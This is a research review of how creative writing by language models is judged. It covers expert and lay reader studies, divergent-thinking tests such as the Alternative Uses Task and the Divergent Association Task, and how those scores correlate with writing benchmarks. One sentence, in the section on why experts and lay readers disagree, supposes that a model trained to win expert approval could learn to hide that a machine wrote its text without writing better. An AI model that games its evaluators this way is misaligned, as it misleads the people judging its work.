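Studies that use only experts can't show how other readers would have judged the same texts. *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2024) collected stories from 60 models and 60 members of the British public. Each story had to include three cue words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send", in at most five sentences. The instructions also ruled out the obvious plot, which for these words was posting a letter.

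The researchers kept 431 stories of suitable length. The experts were two psychology graduate students with creative writing experience, who were less specialised than the literary agents and professors in *Art or Artifice?*. Ninety-six lay raters judged 273 of the stories, with five ratings per story, and Claude, Gemini and GPT-4 served as LLM judges. All the judges rated creativity on a five-point scale and guessed whether a person or an AI had written the story.

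| Judges | Mean creativity, human stories | Mean creativity, AI stories | Correct guesses of authorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.58 | 2.33 | 94% |
| Lay raters | 2.45 | 3.65 | 81% |
| LLM judges | 2.41 | 4.26 | 71% |

Automatic measures broadly agreed with the experts' judgments. The human stories were more varied, surprising and novel, while the models' stories were longer and had more complex sentences. The phrase "in the heart of the" appeared 33 times in the models' stories, but no five-word phrase appeared more than twice in the human stories.

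The researchers then tested which measures predicted each group's ratings. The experts gave higher ratings to stories that were semantically distant from the other stories written from the same cue words. The lay raters and the LLM judges rated such stories lower and rated stories with a more varied vocabulary higher. Ismayilzada and colleagues conclude that complex language creates an illusion of creativity for untrained readers.

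That may be right, but the analysis pools human and AI stories. About half the stories are by AI and resemble one another, so a human story will usually be far from the average. Semantic distance therefore partly indicates whether a human or an AI wrote a story, and it would predict the ratings of anyone who preferred the human stories, whatever their reason. An analysis of the AI stories alone would be a better test.

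The study also suggests that adding criteria does not always add information. The judges rated originality, surprise and effectiveness as well as creativity, but the experts' ratings on the four scales correlated at 0.83 to 0.89. The researchers ended up analysing only creativity.

### Imitating well-known authors

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared models with trained writers. Twenty-eight writers, nearly all from leading American MFA programmes, imitated 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. The writers worked from 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of what the new passage should contain. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions. In a second condition, the researchers fine-tuned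 a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors.

Readers compared one human passage with one AI passage, without knowing which was which, and chose the better-written one. In a separate task, they chose the one closer to the original author's style. The expert readers were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and the lay readers were 516 college-educated people.

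The paper reports odds ratios, which are easy to misread here. Each one divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human passage. If readers choose the AI passage 58% of the time, those odds are 1.38 and 0.72, and the ratio is about 1.9. The paper's ratio of 1.87 for expert readers therefore means they chose the fine-tuned AI's passage 58% of the time, a much smaller preference than "1.87 times the odds" suggests. The table converts all the ratios this way.

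| Chance of choosing the AI passage | Experts | Lay readers |
|---|---|---|
| Better written, prompted models | 27% | 57% |
| Closer in style, prompted models | 29% | 51% |
| Better written, fine-tuned model | 58% | 70% |
| Closer in style, fine-tuned model | 74% | 80% |

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) describes the same experiment with 131 lay judges and reports stronger expert preferences. Experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of cases with prompted models and the AI passage in 62% of cases with fine-tuned models. These figures come from majority votes of three experts, which exaggerate how strongly individual readers lean.

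The lay readers preferred AI writing on average, but they hardly agreed with one another. Their kappa for writing quality with prompted models was 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the experts. At a kappa of 0.08, two lay readers chose the same passage only about 55% of the time, so a program could match a single lay reader's choice on at most about 66% of such pairs.

The experts' change in preference after fine-tuning is the most important result, though it rests on a small sample. Each fine-tuned model wrote one passage, which the researchers paired with three human ones, so the result depends on 30 AI texts. The 95% confidence interval for how often experts preferred the AI passage on quality runs from about 52% to 63%. Each model had also trained on an author's complete works, while the writers had 20 sample passages and what they already knew. Because the instructions supplied the content,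 the experiment didn't test whether a model can invent a plot or sustain a novel. Still, it shows that in 2025 fine-tuning could remove enough of what experts disliked about machine prose to win a narrow majority of their choices between short passages.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers after revealing which passages were AI-generated. Many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing, and some decided that the value of writing lay in its process and intention rather than in the finished text. That view is close to Runco's objection to judging creativity by the product alone.

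### Evidence on newer models

There is much less expert evidence on the models of 2026. *POLARIS* (2026), which trains small models to write long stories, had two readers with copyediting experience judge 60 samples without telling them which model wrote each one. All the samples were by models, so the results can't show how any model compares with a professional writer. *Fabula* (2026), a paper on a storytelling tool, says that new models' apparent writing skills are improving, but the experiment it cites is the fine-tuning study of GPT-4o.

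Recent models still have recognisable habits. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) gathered stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 laboratories. Frontier models could identify the laboratory behind a text, although they had trouble with open-weight models. When they called a text AI-written, the features they cited matched those found in earlier research. An expert reader might notice the same features, but a text can be recognisable without being bad. The pass rates from 2023 and the edit counts from 2024 should not be used in place of a new expert reading.

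### Why experts and lay readers disagree

One likely cause is that experts know more clichés. A phrase such as "a sense of unease" becomes tiresome only to someone who has read it many times. In the imitation study, experts chose a prompted model's passage less often the more confidently Pangram, a detection program, identified it as AI-written. Lay readers showed no such pattern. The density of clichés explained about 16% of the link between detection and the experts' choices, and three measures of style together explained about 25%, leaving most of the link unexplained.

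Lay readers in the imitation study praised flow, organisation and clarity, often because a passage was easier to follow, while experts wrote about narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. Language models are good at writing smooth, orderly paragraphs, so a reader who mainly wants those qualities has little reason to mark their writing down.

In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) looked for the same division in five earlier datasets with 101 readers. They measured 17 features of each story, trained a separate model to predict each reader's preferences, and grouped readers by the features that mattered most in the predictions. One group, mostly lay readers, gave more weight to readability and to sentence length and complexity. The other, mostly critics and writers, gave more weight to variety of themes, rhythm and changes of emotion.

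But the two kinds of reader read different stories. One set of lay readers compared film synopses by a small model with ones by average writers, and preferred the AI's 58% of the time. A group of critics compared GPT-4's synopses with those of the novelist Patricio Pron, and preferred the AI's 13% of the time. The quality of the human writing could explain much of that difference. Also, a feature can predict a person's preferences only if it varies among the stories they read. The studies in which both groups judged the same texts are stronger evidence that the readers themselves differ.

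Expert and lay readers may also differ in effort. The experts in *Art or Artifice?* spent half an hour or more on each story and had to justify 14 answers. In the imitation study, experts earned $75 for judging the quality of ten pairs, while lay readers earned about $15 an hour. Some lay raters may not do the reading themselves. Veselovsky and colleagues estimated in 2023 that 33–46% of crowd workers used language models to complete their tasks. If that happened in the cue-word study, it would help explain why the lay raters' scores resembled those of the LLM judges. None of these studies varied reading time while keeping the readers the same, so they can't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of effort.

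Finally, experts may mark a story down because they think a machine wrote it. Such suspicions already affect how people receive fiction. In May 2026, for example, the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize faced accusations of using AI. Hiding the author's name doesn't remove the problem if readers can guess whether a machine wrote the story, and the experts in the cue-word study guessed correctly 94% of the time.

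However, recognizing a story as AI-written doesn't by itself lead to a low score. The lay raters in that study identified the author 81% of the time and still rated the AI stories higher. In *Art or Artifice?*, experts attributed more than 80% of GPT-4's stories to AI but more often attributed Claude's to an amateur, even though the two models passed nearly the same number of tests.

Researchers could measure how much suspicion of AI authorship affects experts' judgments by giving them the same passages with different author labels. If experts reject a passage mainly because they recognise its source, a model trained to win their approval could learn to hide the source of its writing without learning to write better.

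## Divergent-thinking tests given to language models

Psychologists' tests of creative thinking take minutes, while a panel of experts needs hours to judge a few stories. Researchers can also compare a model's test score with those of hundreds or thousands of people. Most of these tests measure divergent thinking, but the Remote Associates Test measures convergent thinking, which means finding one answer that fits several clues.

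Psychologists designed divergent-thinking tests for people, who forget things and work under time limits. Researchers have to adapt the tests for models, and the adaptations affect the scores.

### The Alternative Uses Task

A person taking the Alternative Uses Task sees the name of an everyday object, such as a brick, and lists as many creative uses for it as possible in two or three minutes. In *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative*, Hubert, Awa and Zabelina (2024) told participants that their ideas could be silly or strange, and that a few good ones were better than many uncreative ones.

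A time limit has little effect on a model, so researchers tell it how many uses to list. Hubert and colleagues matched each GPT-4 session to one person. For example, they asked for six uses in the 52nd session because participant 52 had given six valid answers. *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (2026) matches 481 lists by GPT-5-mini to human lists in the same way. Other studies give different instructions, so scores aren't comparable across these versions of the test. *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026) asks models for five uses, while Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025), in *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?*, asked for 100. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) asks for "feasible" uses of a rope, each in at most five words.

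Traditional scoring covers fluency (the number of uses), flexibility (the number of different categories) and originality (how rare each use is among everyone's answers). Rarity depends on who else took the test and when. Olson, Nahas and colleagues, in *Naming unrelated words predicts creativity*, give the example of using a paper clip to change a phone's smart card, which was a rare answer around 2010 but one of the most common by 2021. Longer lists also have an advantage because they are more likely to include a rare use.

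Raters can instead score each use directly. In *Putting GPT-3's Creativity to the (Alternative Uses) Test*, Stevenson, Smal and colleagues (2022) had two trained judges rate originality, usefulness and surprise from 1 to 5. On a sample of about a tenth of the answers, the judges' intraclass correlation for originality was 0.57. It rose to 0.78 once the researchers removed invalid and incomplete answers, which had therefore caused much of the disagreement.

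The simplest automatic score is the semantic distance between the use and the object. It costs little to run and is repeatable, but the programs that compute it often ignore word order, so using a pen to "record a break" scores the same as using one to "break a record". Different wordings of the same idea can also get different scores, as happens with "do a collage" and a longer description of making the same collage.

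The choice of object can matter more than who is answering. In the study by Hubert and colleagues, people's uses for a fork had an average distance of 0.79, and their uses for a rope 0.68. GPT-4 scored higher on both objects, at 0.84 and 0.79, but its uses for a rope were no more distant than people's uses for a fork. GPT-4's answers were also more elaborate, so their length may account for some of its lead.

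In *Automating creativity assessment with SemDis*, Beaty and Johnson tested semantic distance on the simpler noun-and-verb task that Heinen and Johnson used. Distance correlated almost perfectly with human ratings of novelty but only moderately with ratings of creativity. The near-perfect correlation may not hold for the longer answers of the Alternative Uses Task.

Haase and colleagues used OpenScoring, a service whose language model predicts originality ratings. Such a scorer can use the meaning of a whole phrase. But even if its scores match raters' scores on people's answers, they may not match on models' answers, which can differ in length and style.

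Researchers also prompt general-purpose models to judge creativity. *Do LLMs Agree on the Creativity Evaluation of Alternative Uses?* (2024) has models write common, creative and highly creative uses for objects such as a cotton swab, then checks the judges against the level each prompt asked for. A judge that does well on this test can identify the requested level, which may differ from how creative people find the use.

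### The Torrance tests and the Remote Associates Test

The Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking are a commercial set of verbal and drawing exercises. In *The originality of machines*, Guzik, Byrge and Gilde (2023) used the verbal form, which has six timed activities. The test-taker asks questions about a picture, guesses what caused the scene, guesses what will follow, improves a product, lists unusual uses for an object, and imagines the results of an improbable event, such as all children becoming giants for one day a week. The publisher's scorers mark the answers for fluency, flexibility and originality and convert the totals to national percentiles.

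ChatGPT could not process images at the time, so the researchers described the pictures in words. They replaced the time limits with the test's limits on the number of answers. Assistants copied GPT-4's answers by hand so that the scorers could not tell them from students' answers.

In the Remote Associates Test, a person sees three words and looks for a fourth that links them. For cottage, Swiss and cake, the answer is cheese. *Optimally sequencing semantic search predicts creativity* allowed 15 seconds for each of eight items, while *Cognitive and Affective Aspects of Creative Option Generation in Everyday Life Situations* allowed 15 minutes for all 16. Both counted correct answers. A language model gets the same three words in a prompt.

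This test needs no raters, but models can easily memorise its fixed answers. When Stevenson and colleagues gave GPT-3 the test and some insight puzzles, several responses appeared to come word for word from journal articles or test manuals.

### The Divergent Association Task

Olson and colleagues designed the Divergent Association Task (DAT) to avoid the need for human raters and to prevent differences in list length. A person writes ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible in all their meanings and uses, without using proper nouns or technical terms. Most people finish in about a minute and a half. Models usually get nearly the same instructions, sometimes with an added request to format the answer as a list.

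The program keeps the first seven valid nouns, so a person can misspell a few and still get a score. It looks up each noun's embedding in GloVe, a model built from word patterns in billions of web pages, and calculates

DAT = 100 × mean of (1 − cos(wᵢ, wⱼ)) over all pairs

where wᵢ and wⱼ are the embeddings of two different nouns. Seven nouns make 21 pairs.

Here is a toy case with only three words, A, B and C:

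| Pair | Cosine | 100 × (1 − cosine) |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.1 | 90 |
| A and C | 0.2 | 80 |
| B and C | 0.3 | 70 |
| **Mean** | | **80** |

The score can theoretically range from 0 to 200, but people usually score between 65 and 90. In one of Olson and colleagues' samples, the mean was 78.4 and the standard deviation was 6.35. A list of body parts such as "arm", "eyes" and "feet" scored 50, and a list that included "hippo", "jumper" and "violin" scored 95. Each word belongs to six of the 21 pairs, so replacing one with a word that is 10 points further from each of the other six raises the score by 60 / 21, or about 2.9 points, nearly half a standard deviation.

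The DAT doesn't test whether an answer is useful. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) classifies it as a test with no convergent component, so the DAT covers at most novelty, which is half of the standard definition of creativity.

### Early results on GPT-3 and GPT-4

Stevenson and colleagues asked GPT-3 and 42 psychology students in Amsterdam to come up with uses for a book, a fork and a tin can. They analysed 774 human answers and 781 from GPT-3. Judges who did not know the source of each answer rated the students' answers as slightly more original and surprising and GPT-3's as more useful. The gap in usefulness was about three times the gap in originality. In both sets, the more original answers tended to be less useful (correlations of −0.56 and −0.61). The students wrote in Dutch and the researchers translated their answers, which may have made them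 less witty. The researchers had also tuned GPT-3's instructions and settings beforehand, while the students got only brief instructions.

The results for GPT-4 a year later were very different. Guzik and colleagues compared eight GPT-4 submissions on the Torrance tests with those of 24 students. All eight reached the 99th percentile for fluency and originality, while the students averaged the 61st and 59th. GPT-4 averaged the 97th percentile for flexibility, but its flexibility advantage over the students was not statistically significant on the tasks of guessing causes, guessing consequences or improving a product.

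The fluency result is weak evidence about creativity, because GPT-4 was limited by number of answers and the students by time. This difference also affected originality scores, because the test gives a point for each rare idea. If 40% of everyone's ideas are rare, a student with time to write 10 uses gets 4 points, and a model that fills all 50 places gets 20. But the number of answers can't fully explain GPT-4's originality score, because the scorers judged 95% of its answers on the improbable-event activity to be original, compared with 24% of the students'.

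Hubert and colleagues removed the difference in list length between GPT-4 and 151 people and still found GPT-4's ideas more original. On the DAT, GPT-4 averaged 84.6 and the people averaged 77.0. MIT Technology Review's *AI just beat a human test for creativity* (2023) covered a study in which chatbots had higher average scores than people on the Alternative Uses Task, but *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) describes the literature as contradictory, possibly because of differences in method. Instructions are one such difference. Hubert and colleagues told both people and GPT-4 that ideas need not be practical, which took usefulness, the quality on which GPT-3 had done best, out of the comparison.

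### Fourteen models in early 2025

Haase and colleagues tested 14 models in February and March 2025. They gave each model the DAT 100 times with the test's name in the prompt and 100 times without it. The table gives average percentiles relative to human scores for half of the models. Its Alternative Uses Task results are from the prompt that asked for unconventional ideas.

| Model | DAT, test not named | DAT, test named | Alternative Uses |
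|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 | 82 | 71 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75 | 82 | 70 |
| GPT-4.5 | 71 | 75 | 69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49 | 78 | 69 |
| GPT-4o | 37 | 43 | 78 |
| o3-mini | 27 | 36 | 77 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 7B | 33 | 23 | 72 |

Haase and colleagues tested 14 models. All of them beat the average person on the Alternative Uses Task, but about half scored below the human average on the Divergent Association Task (DAT). The researchers found no evidence of progress since 2023. The best DAT averages only matched the 83rd percentile that an earlier study had reported for GPT-4. They also note that GPT-4o scored far lower than GPT-4 had, but the two are different models, so this doesn't show that any one model got worse.

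Only 3 of 1,061 Alternative Uses results from language models (0.28%) reached the top tenth of human scores. Haase and colleagues conclude that people are about 36 times as likely to produce standout ideas. That probably overstates the difference. Each result appears to be a score for a whole list of uses. The prompts asked for 100 uses per list, while people in the comparison sample gave about seven per object. An average over 100 ideas varies less by chance than an average over seven, so it is less likely to be extremely high, even if the list contains several excellent ideas.

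### A comparison with 100,000 people

*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 100,000 people on the DAT. The people came from five English-speaking countries and were split equally between men and women and among five age groups. Each model took the test 500 times, always in a new conversation.

In the main comparison, only GPT-4 had a significantly higher mean than the people. GeminiPro tied with them, and the others, including Claude 3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-turbo, scored lower. GPT-4-turbo was released after GPT-4, so a newer version isn't always better at this test. The researchers also tested a wider set of models released between January 2023 and June 2025. Several scored above the human mean, but none scored above the mean of the top half of people.

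If scores follow a bell curve, the mean of the top half is at about the 79th percentile and the mean of the top tenth is at about the 96th. A model could therefore outscore 75% of people and still score below the mean of the top half.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the models. People made the top groups on a single attempt, which was lucky for some of them, while each model's score is an average over all its valid attempts. Olson and colleagues found that people's scores two weeks apart correlated at 0.73. If the same holds here, the top half would average around the 72nd percentile on a second attempt and the top tenth around the 90th, so the best people would still be ahead of the models, but by less.

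The researchers then varied GPT-4's temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses each word. Its mean score rose with temperature and reached 85.6 at the highest setting, higher than 72% of the human scores. By the estimate above, this is roughly what the top half would average on a second attempt.

Telling GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to vary the words' etymology raised their scores, but telling the models to use opposites lowered them, since words such as "light" and "darkness" occur in similar contexts and have similar embeddings. When the researchers asked only for a list of ten words, every model scored lower than with the DAT instructions, so the models were responding to the request for different words.

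A model's percentile depends on which people it is compared with. The 100,000 people took the test on its website after hearing about it from the news or other people, so they may have been unusually interested in word tests. A score of 85.6 was higher than 72% of their scores. It would have been higher than roughly nine in ten of the scores from the 151 paid participants in the study by Hubert and colleagues, assuming those scores followed a bell curve.

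### What these comparisons assume

A short word test like the DAT is useful in people because it predicts other measures of creativity. Olson and colleagues found that DAT scores correlated with originality on the Alternative Uses Task at 0.32 in two samples, and at 0.50 among participants who had followed the instructions closely. If the two tests measured the same ability in models, models that scored well on one should tend to score well on the other. But across the averages of Haase and colleagues' 14 models, the Alternative Uses Task correlated at about −0.48 with the version of the DAT that named the test. With so few models, the true correlation could be zero, but it is unlikely to be as high as in people. The models' Alternative Uses averages were also close together, which makes any correlation harder to detect.

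Divergent-thinking tests work differently for people and language models, partly because a person has to search memory under pressure and suppress obvious answers. *CREATE* (2026) argues that such tests are comparatively easy for language models, which can work with far more text at once, and that models' scores on the standard versions have reached the ceiling. Nakajima and colleagues showed that randomly drawn nouns can get a high DAT score, so a high score doesn't require creative thinking.

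Comparisons also assume that the test is new to the model. This assumption is least safe for the Remote Associates Test, because its answers are published. The Alternative Uses Task has no answer key, but lists of uses for bricks and paper clips are common in the research literature, and Haase and colleagues suggest that this may explain why all the models they tested did well on it. The DAT's rules and some high-scoring lists have been public since 2021. Merely naming the test raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet from the 49th percentile to the 78th. The model may have learned from its training data what good answers look like, or the name may have made the goal clearer. The Torrance tests are safer because the publisher keeps the items secret, although their formats are well known. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues recommend new tasks that researchers keep private until testing.

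The last assumption is that a sample of answers represents the model. Many early studies used only one or a few attempts, but the same model can score very differently on the same prompt. In Haase and colleagues' study, GPT-4.5 averaged the 75th percentile on the DAT, yet 6 of its 100 attempts fell below the human average. Across all 14 models, single attempts ranged from below the 1st percentile to above the 99th.

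Repeating the test gives a more precise average, but 500 attempts by one model are not equivalent to 500 people. They all come from one system with one prompt and one temperature, so a small margin of error means only that another 500 attempts under the same conditions would have a similar average. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues also excluded attempts with fewer than seven valid words, and the weaker models tended to break the rules more often. The averages for these models therefore describe only the attempts that followed the instructions, while a user would also see the attempts that didn't.

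## Whether test scores predict creative work

A model's score on a word test matters to a developer if models with high scores also write better stories or have better ideas. Psychologists have long studied whether people's test scores predict their creative work, and have found a weak link.

### The evidence in people

The main support for the Divergent Association Task (DAT) is its correlation of about 0.3 to 0.5 with the Alternative Uses Task. To compare test scores with creative work, researchers often use questionnaires about people's achievements. The Creative Achievement Questionnaire covers ten fields, including music, creative writing and scientific discovery. Each field has eight items, ranging from no training or achievement to awards or published works (Karwowski, Czerwonka and colleagues, 2021, *How Is Intelligence Test Performance Associated with Creative Achievement?*).

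Samuel Schapiro and colleagues cite two meta-analyses of divergent-thinking tests, such as the Alternative Uses Task, in *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* Kim (2008) found a correlation of about 0.22 between test scores and self-reported creative achievement, and Said-Metwaly, Taylor and colleagues found about 0.17 in *Divergent Thinking and Creative Achievement*. A correlation of 0.2 means the two measures share 4% of their variance. Intelligence tests do about as well. Karwowski and colleagues combined 117 correlations from 30 studies and found an overall correlation of 0.16.

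*Do dimensional psychopathology measures relate to creative achievement or divergent thinking?* points out that achievement also depends on motivation, persistence, opportunity and resources, and no two-minute test measures those.

The two links can't simply be joined. If A correlates with B at r₁ and B correlates with C at r₂, the correlation between A and C can be anywhere in the range

r₁r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

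If the Alternative Uses Task is typical of divergent-thinking tests, it correlates at about 0.4 with the Divergent Association Task (DAT) and about 0.2 with creative achievement. The correlation between the DAT and achievement could then be anywhere from −0.82 to 0.98. If the DAT were related to achievement only through whatever the Alternative Uses Task measures, the correlation would be the product, 0.08. Jay Olson, who led the work on the DAT, said in Medical Xpress' *People who are more creative can think of ideas with greater 'distances'* (2021) that it measures "only a sliver of one type of creativity".

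Researchers can check the link more directly in models, because they can give the same model a word test and a writing task on the same day. The correlation might be higher than in people, since a model's story doesn't depend on years of persistence or luck, or lower, if models get high scores in ways that people don't.

### Random nouns and the Conditional DAT

Nakajima and colleagues found that random nouns match or beat models on the DAT, which is a reason to suspect the second. They collected 500 lists from each of 15 models, ranging from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at up to three temperatures, and scored them with sentence embeddings. The result held at every temperature. The comparison slightly favours the random lists, because the models had to avoid technical terms, while the random nouns came from WordNet, which contains many.

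Nakajima and colleagues designed the Conditional DAT to exclude random answers by adding a cue word. The model must name ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible but still associated with the cue. For "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash's list included "fragmentation", "harmony", "coalition" and "inclusion". The researchers used 539 cues, and scored each model in two steps:

1. The program calculates each list's appropriateness, which is 100 × (1 + the cosine between a noun and the cue), averaged over the first seven valid nouns. A statistical test compares the model's values with those of random lists. A model whose average isn't significantly higher drops out.
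2. For the models that remain, the program calculates the ordinary DAT score of each list. The average over all cues is the model's creativity score.

Smaller, faster models such as GPT-4o mini generally scored higher than larger ones, whose nouns stayed closer to the cue and to one another. Nakajima and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning and safety training make large models' answers more appropriate and less novel. They present this as a hypothesis because the models also differ in size, architecture and training data.

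The scoring rule may explain some of the result. All 15 models passed the appropriateness gate, so novelty alone determined the ranking. The gate is easy to pass. With about 500 lists on each side, a model needs an average only about 0.2 standard deviations above that of the random lists, and even the weakest model was more than 2 above. Once past the gate, a model gains nothing by staying close to the cue, and it loses novelty. If two nouns each have a cosine of 0.5 with the cue and are otherwise unrelated, their cosine with each other is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and their distance score is 75. If their cosine with the cue falls to 0.3, the distance score rises to 91. A model that follows the cue more loosely will therefore tend to get a higher creativity score.

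Nakajima and colleagues also compared the models with people and found that the smaller models came closer to the human average for novelty. But that average comes from 99 lists by 11 people, nine of them native Dutch speakers, and the researchers treat the comparison as exploratory.

### Association chains

*Deep Associations, High Creativity* (Qiu and Hu, 2025) introduces another word test, Parallel Association Chain Evaluation (PACE). The model gets a seed word, such as "rock", and names three words associated with it. Each of the three becomes the second word in a separate 20-word chain that starts with the seed, and every new word should follow only from the one before. A chain might begin "rock", "stone", "pebble", "beach", "sand", "hourglass", "time".

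The program measures how far each word lies from all the earlier words in its chain, and averages the results. For a chain of L words,

PACE = mean over i = 2, …, L of [mean over j < i of (1 − cos(wᵢ, wⱼ))]

If the second word in a three-word chain lies 0.3 from the first, and the third lies 0.7 from the first and 0.5 from the second, then the second word contributes 0.3 and the third contributes 0.6, the average of its two distances. The chain's score is the average of these contributions, 0.45. A chain that keeps returning to the same topic scores low. Qiu and Hu used 110 seed words, and a model's score is the average over all its chains.

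The PACE study tested 30 models and compared their ranking with several leaderboards. The rank correlation was 0.74 with the creative writing ranking of Chatbot Arena, a website where users see two anonymous models' answers to their prompt and vote for the better one. The study takes this as evidence that PACE measures creativity. But PACE also had a correlation of 0.66 with the Arena's overall ranking, which covers every kind of request, and 0.51 with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. A test that measured only general capability would produce much the same pattern.

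### Fifty-five models and seven benchmarks

Schapiro and colleagues tried to separate creativity from general capability. They gave the DAT, the Conditional DAT, PACE and the Remote Associates Test to 55 models from ten developers, including newer models than the earlier studies tested, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They then compared the scores with results on seven benchmarks.

Three of the benchmarks concern creative writing. The Arena's ratings come from users' votes. In EQ-Bench, Claude Sonnet compares models' answers to 32 prompts using nine criteria. In Mazur, named after its maker, models write short stories that include a set of required elements, and several language models grade the stories on about 18 questions. Hivemind and NoveltyBench measure output diversity. In Kombine, models find analogies between unrelated things and combine them into new concepts, and in LiveIdeaBench,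 they propose a research idea based on one keyword.

The researchers report two correlations for each pair of test and benchmark. What they call validity is the plain correlation between the test scores and the benchmark scores. What they call specificity is the correlation between the test scores and the remainders left after they predict each model's benchmark score from its MMLU-Pro score with a straight line and subtract the prediction from the actual score. If the line predicts an Arena rating of 1,350 and the model has 1,400, the remainder is 50. A test that only detects capable models should therefore have a specificity near zero. Psychologists make similar corrections for intelligence. *The Relationship between Intelligence and Divergent Thinking* (Gerwig, Miroshnik and colleagues, 2021) reports a correlation of 0.25 between the two across 112 studies.

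Each cell below gives validity first and specificity second. An asterisk marks a correlation that is statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Benchmark | Models | DAT | Conditional DAT | PACE | Remote Associates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena writing | 54 | 0.49* / 0.39* | 0.00 / 0.01 | 0.71* / 0.41* | 0.62* / 0.15 |
| EQ-Bench writing | 35 | 0.76* / 0.53* | 0.04 / 0.01 | 0.71* / 0.30 | 0.44* / 0.08 |
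| Mazur writing | 21 | 0.61* / 0.68* | 0.29 / 0.39 | 0.76* / 0.52* | 0.51* / 0.28 |
| Hivemind diversity | 25 | 0.30 / −0.01 | 0.25 / 0.31 | −0.05 / 0.07 | −0.24 / −0.12 |
| NoveltyBench | 27 | 0.06 / 0.08 | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.10 / 0.17 | −0.02 / −0.01 |
| Kombine | 20 | 0.69* / 0.32 | −0.06 / −0.26 | 0.70* / 0.22 | 0.58* / 0.14 |
| LiveIdeaBench | 28 | 0.23 / 0.20 | 0.05 / −0.04 | 0.44* / 0.28 | 0.23 / 0.07 |

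The number of models is the number used to measure validity. Specificity is often based on fewer models because some have no MMLU-Pro score. PACE's validity on LiveIdeaBench is based on 25 models.

The DAT is the only test with significant results in both columns on all three writing benchmarks. PACE has higher validity on two of them but loses more of it when general capability is controlled for. The Remote Associates Test loses nearly all of its validity. Its scores ranged from 0% for the smallest Llama model to 97% for several large ones, and they appear to reflect mostly what MMLU-Pro already measures.

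The Conditional DAT doesn't predict scores on any of the seven benchmarks, although its designers built it to fix the DAT's main flaw. When Schapiro and colleagues scored the same lists for appropriateness alone, the scores correlated with Arena ratings at 0.50, while scores for novelty alone correlated at −0.12. Users tended to prefer the writing of models whose nouns stayed close to the cue. This doesn't show that the smaller models were less creative, because users may prefer coherent writing to original writing. But it doesn't support the idea that models with high Conditional DAT scores do better creative work.

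MMLU-Pro exam scores predicted Arena writing ratings better than any of the creativity tests did, with a correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for PACE and 0.49 for the DAT. If the scores follow bell curves, the model with the higher exam score has the higher writing rating in about 84% of pairs, and the model with the higher DAT score does in about 66%. Adding the DAT to the exam would raise the explained variance in Arena ratings from roughly 76% to 80%. The DAT is more useful on the Mazur benchmark, where the exam's correlation is only 0.47.

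### How firm the DAT result is

The DAT's specificity figures are averages over three embeddings. With GloVe alone, which Olson and colleagues used for the original test, specificity falls to 0.29 on the Arena and 0.31 on EQ-Bench, and only the Mazur result stays significant. Even if no test had any real relation to the benchmarks, one or two of the table's 28 specificity figures would be expected to be false positives. The DAT's three positive results on writing are unlikely to be pure chance, but their exact size is uncertain. Many of the 54 models are versions of one another, so they provide less evidence than 54 unrelated systems would.

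MMLU-Pro is an imperfect measure of general capability, especially among the best models. GPT-5 scored 0.87 on it and GPT-5.4 scored 0.88, yet their EQ-Bench ratings were 1,301 and 2,019. Correcting for MMLU-Pro therefore treats nearly all of that gap as unrelated to capability. Creativity may explain some of the gap, but GPT-5.4 may also follow instructions better or have had more training on style. If newer models improve in these ways and also name nouns that are further apart in meaning, the DAT will appear to predict writing quality for reasons that have little to do with creativity.

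The choice of judges matters too. Language models do all the scoring on EQ-Bench, Mazur and LiveIdeaBench, and part of it on Kombine. The DAT's specificity is higher on the two writing benchmarks with LLM judges (0.53 and 0.68) than on the one where people vote (0.39). In the cue-word study by Ismayilzada and colleagues, LLM judges favoured a varied vocabulary, while experts favoured stories unlike the others. A model that readily uses unusual nouns could therefore score well both on the DAT and with an LLM judge, even if an expert would find its stories ordinary. No benchmark in the study used expert readers, so its results don't rule this out.

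### A limit on specificity

A benchmark that closely follows general capability leaves little else for a test to predict. Schapiro and colleagues prove an upper limit. Let v be a test's validity and R the correlation between the benchmark and general capability, both positive. Then

specificity ≤ v√(1 − R²) + R√(1 − v²)

The proof uses the same restriction on three correlations as the chain from the DAT to human achievement. If a is the test's own correlation with capability, then

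specificity = (v − aR) / √(1 − R²)

so specificity is highest when a is as low as possible. The lowest value that v and R allow is vR − √((1 − v²)(1 − R²)), and substituting it for a gives the limit.

A test that predicts Arena ratings perfectly has v = 1, which makes the second term zero. With R = 0.87, its specificity can be at most √(1 − 0.87²), or about 0.49, because most of what it predicts is also general capability. NoveltyBench scores have a much weaker correlation with MMLU-Pro (−0.32), so a test that predicted them perfectly could reach 0.95.

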